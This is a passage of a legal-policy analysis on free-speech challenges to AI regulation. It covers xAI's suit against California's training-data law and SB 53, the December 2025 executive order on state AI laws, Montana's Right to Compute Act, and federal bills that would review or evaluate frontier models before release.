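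Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request to block AB 2013, California's AI training data law, on 4 March 2026. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* explains that he treated the law as requiring disclosure directly to the public rather than a report to the government. Under a 2025 precedent on drug prices, strict scrutiny generally applies to direct disclosures unless they are commercial speech. He concluded that AB 2013's disclosures probably were commercial speech because they helped customers compare AI models.

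xAI had argued that California really wanted to influence what its models say by exposing biased training data. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes the judge's answer that the language about bias came from a labour federation that supported the bill. It did not appear in the statute.

California's victory was limited. Bernal applied *Central Hudson* instead of *Zauderer*, a test that is easier for the state to meet, and he thought it too early to decide whether the law demanded more than necessary. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that he warned xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning later.

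xAI appealed. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief that this free-speech organization at Columbia University filed in the case in July. The institute argued that the public needs to know more about how companies build these systems, and that transparency laws can help people decide "as both consumers and citizens". Free-speech advocates are therefore divided over compelled disclosure. At the hearing on 18 November, the judges appeared sceptical of xAI's case, as Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported. Judges' questions are only a rough guide to how they will rule.

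Even a clear victory for California would leave SB 53 open to challenge. Unlike listing data sources, summarizing a catastrophic risk requires a company to make a judgement about it. Under SB 53, a developer that believes talk of AI catastrophe is science fiction must still publish a document on the subject, organized around the state's definition of catastrophic risk.

The state can fairly reply that the law does not tell developers what to conclude. The committee read it as requiring them to explain "whether and how" they manage these risks, so a sceptical developer could presumably use the document to explain why it thinks the risks are negligible. The court in *X Corp.* also suggested that a state could require companies to disclose their existing moderation policies, and many frontier developers had published safety frameworks before any law required them.

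A judge might uphold part of SB 53 and block the rest. The Ninth Circuit recently did this with California's climate disclosure rules. Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reported that companies must still disclose emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, but that the court had temporarily blocked the requirements to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk. If the line is between measured facts and forecasts, the requirements to disclose a model's release date and the involvement of outside testers would survive, but the requirement to summarize its catastrophic risks might not. A court might treat the confidential summaries sent to the emergency office differently, because the public never sees them.

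Compelled disclosure is still a much smaller burden than a licence. Under SB 53, an unpopular company can release its model without anyone's permission and criticize the law in the document it must publish. Critics of licensing could also weaken their own case by winning the argument against compelled disclosure, because they often said that governments should try milder rules first, usually transparency. If courts strike down transparency laws as well, a government defending a licence could answer that the milder rule was not available.

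### The December 2025 executive order

President Trump's order on state AI laws, published on 16 December (Federal Register, 2025), brought the compelled-disclosure argument into federal policy. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify "onerous" state laws, including any that force models to alter truthful outputs or that may make developers "disclose or report information" in ways that violate the First Amendment.

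Under the order, a new Justice Department task force would challenge state AI laws in court, and states with laws on the list would lose access to some federal broadband money, as far as federal law allowed. But a president cannot repeal state laws by order. Congress would have to override them or a court would have to strike them down, and the Commerce Department's view that a law violates the First Amendment does not bind the courts.

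Another section of the order is hard to reconcile with its concern about compelled speech. It directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal "reporting and disclosure standard" for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. The First Amendment also applies to Congress and federal agencies, so a disclosure requirement that is unconstitutional in a California law would be unconstitutional in a federal rule too. The section makes more sense as part of a campaign for one national rule, the order's stated purpose.

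The Justice Department set up the task force in January 2026. CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations* reported that the internal memo listed interstate commerce, conflict with federal rules and illegality in general as grounds for lawsuits.

In April 2026 xAI sued to block a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", meaning AI decisions that unlawfully disadvantage people because of characteristics such as race or age. The company argued that the law would make it change the answers of its chatbot, Grok, and that the law's disclosure duties compelled speech. According to the National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026), the Justice Department joined the case with a complaint about equal protection, so here too it relied on something other than free speech.

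Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that Colorado had repealed the law by July, though a new federal proposal still used it as an example. The most developed free-speech challenge to an AI disclosure law therefore remains a private company's lawsuit over training data.

A federal transparency law could make the free-speech problem more serious. Bullock examined a 2026 draft bill in Congress that copies some of SB 53's provisions almost word for word and would also let the Commerce Department regulate the "form, manner, and minimum quality" of companies' safety documents. He welcomes this power because it would end barebones frameworks. But an official who can reject a safety document as inadequate has more influence over what the company says, so a court would probably scrutinize such a rule more closely.

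### Montana's right to compute

Montana's legislature adopted the critics' argument most clearly. Its Right to Compute Act, which Governor Greg Gianforte signed in April 2025, treats restrictions on privately owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes as a threat to property and free expression. It defines computing resources broadly enough to include hardware, software and machine-learning systems. The sponsor, State Senator Daniel Zolnikov, presented the act as a defence of individual liberty.

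Montana requires any government restriction on computing to be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. This test is close to strict scrutiny, but it applies whether or not the computing counts as speech. It therefore covers training, where the constitutional case against licensing is weakest. A Montana agency that wanted to require a permit for training would have to show that no less restrictive rule would work.

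The act's protection has large gaps. The act cannot bind Congress, and a later Montana legislature could repeal it or write an exception into a licensing bill. It also protects only lawful uses, so the state could argue that a use it has banned is no longer protected. The act is most useful against agencies and local governments that restrict computing without clear permission from the legislature. It would affect few frontier developers, because they mostly work outside Montana.

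Even this law allows some regulation of AI. It lists several compelling interests, including the safety of critical infrastructure that an AI system controls. Its title refers to required shutdowns of such infrastructure, and the original bill would have required operators to be able to disable the AI and return to human control. The enacted text requires only that an operator write a reasonable risk-management policy that takes account of recognized standards, and a plan prepared under federal rules satisfies this requirement.

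Montana's original shutdown rule would have been easier to defend than the one in SB 1047. It applied to the operator of a particular power station or water system, who can physically turn the AI off, and it did not depend on what a developer had published. Montana's legislators evidently saw no contradiction between a right to compute and special duties for dangerous uses. Howard had proposed a similar division in 2023.

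### A federal veto

The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616), a U.S. Senate bill, took the opposite approach. Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, introduced it on 19 December 2024 with one other Republican, two Democrats and an independent. It would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department to look for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks.

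The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations that were either general-purpose or designed for work in one of those dangerous fields. Release would have worked as follows:

1. The developer runs a test that the office has designed, notifies the office and submits the results.
2. The office may begin a review, which it must finish within 90 days of accepting the notice.
3. It may prohibit deployment if the model poses "insufficiently mitigated" risks to national security, and it must explain why.
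4. The developer can ask for a second review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who has another 90 days.

The bill's definition of deployment expressly included open-source release. Knowingly deploying a prohibited model carried up to 10 years in prison, according to AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), and breaking any of the bill's rules could bring a fine of up to $1 million a day.

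S. 5616 created something more like a veto than a licence. The criminal penalty applied only to models the office had already prohibited, and the bill did not expressly require developers to wait for the review to end. But the Commerce Department could have added a waiting period by regulation, and probably would have, because a veto would be useless after thousands of people had downloaded a model.

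The bill expired with that Congress two weeks later, too soon to attract the scrutiny the CAIP draft had received. It would have been less open than that draft to some of the same objections. The office could test only for the five listed risks, had to measure them against what people could do without the model, and had to use standard scoring rules that Congress would see. No clause let officials consider a company's reputation. The customer-identification rules applied only to sales to foreign persons.

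The bill's timetable is its most vulnerable part. If model weights are speech, 90 days is much longer than the period the Supreme Court found too long for films, and the 90 days would not begin until the office accepted the notice. An official could delay a model without prohibiting it by repeatedly finding the notice incomplete. After a prohibition and an unsuccessful appeal, a developer could have lost six months before going to court, and the bill set no deadline for a judge to rule.

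### Mandatory evaluation without a pass mark

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would have the Department of Energy, which runs the national nuclear-weapons laboratories, create a programme to test systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer could not deploy such a system commercially unless it took part in the programme and gave the department the information it requested, which could include training data, source code and model weights.

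The bill sets no minimum score for models and gives the department no express power to reject a model, so as written it is less restrictive than S. 5616. But it sets no deadline for finishing a test, and it is ambiguous about when a developer counts as complying, though Congress could clarify this in one sentence. If a developer complies only after the department finishes testing, officials could block a release by delaying the test. If it complies as soon as it joins and hands over its files, the bill works more like a duty to notify.

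The penalty is harsher than Romney's in one way, because $1 million a day is the minimum. A small company that broke the law for 30 days through an honest misreading would owe at least $30 million, even if its model was harmless.

The demand for weights is more troubling for civil liberties than the test itself. As with seizures under the CAIP draft, officials would hold working copies of the most capable American models. A developer might also object that the government was searching its most valuable property without any suspicion of wrongdoing. The senators could reply that inspectors routinely examine private premises in other dangerous industries, and that nobody can test a model thoroughly without access to it. Testing the weights on the developer's own computers would reduce the danger while preserving most of the evaluation.

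The department would also have to prepare proposals for permanent oversight, including the "potential nationalization" of artificial superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise. The bill authorizes only a proposal, so Congress would have to pass another law before the government could take over a company.
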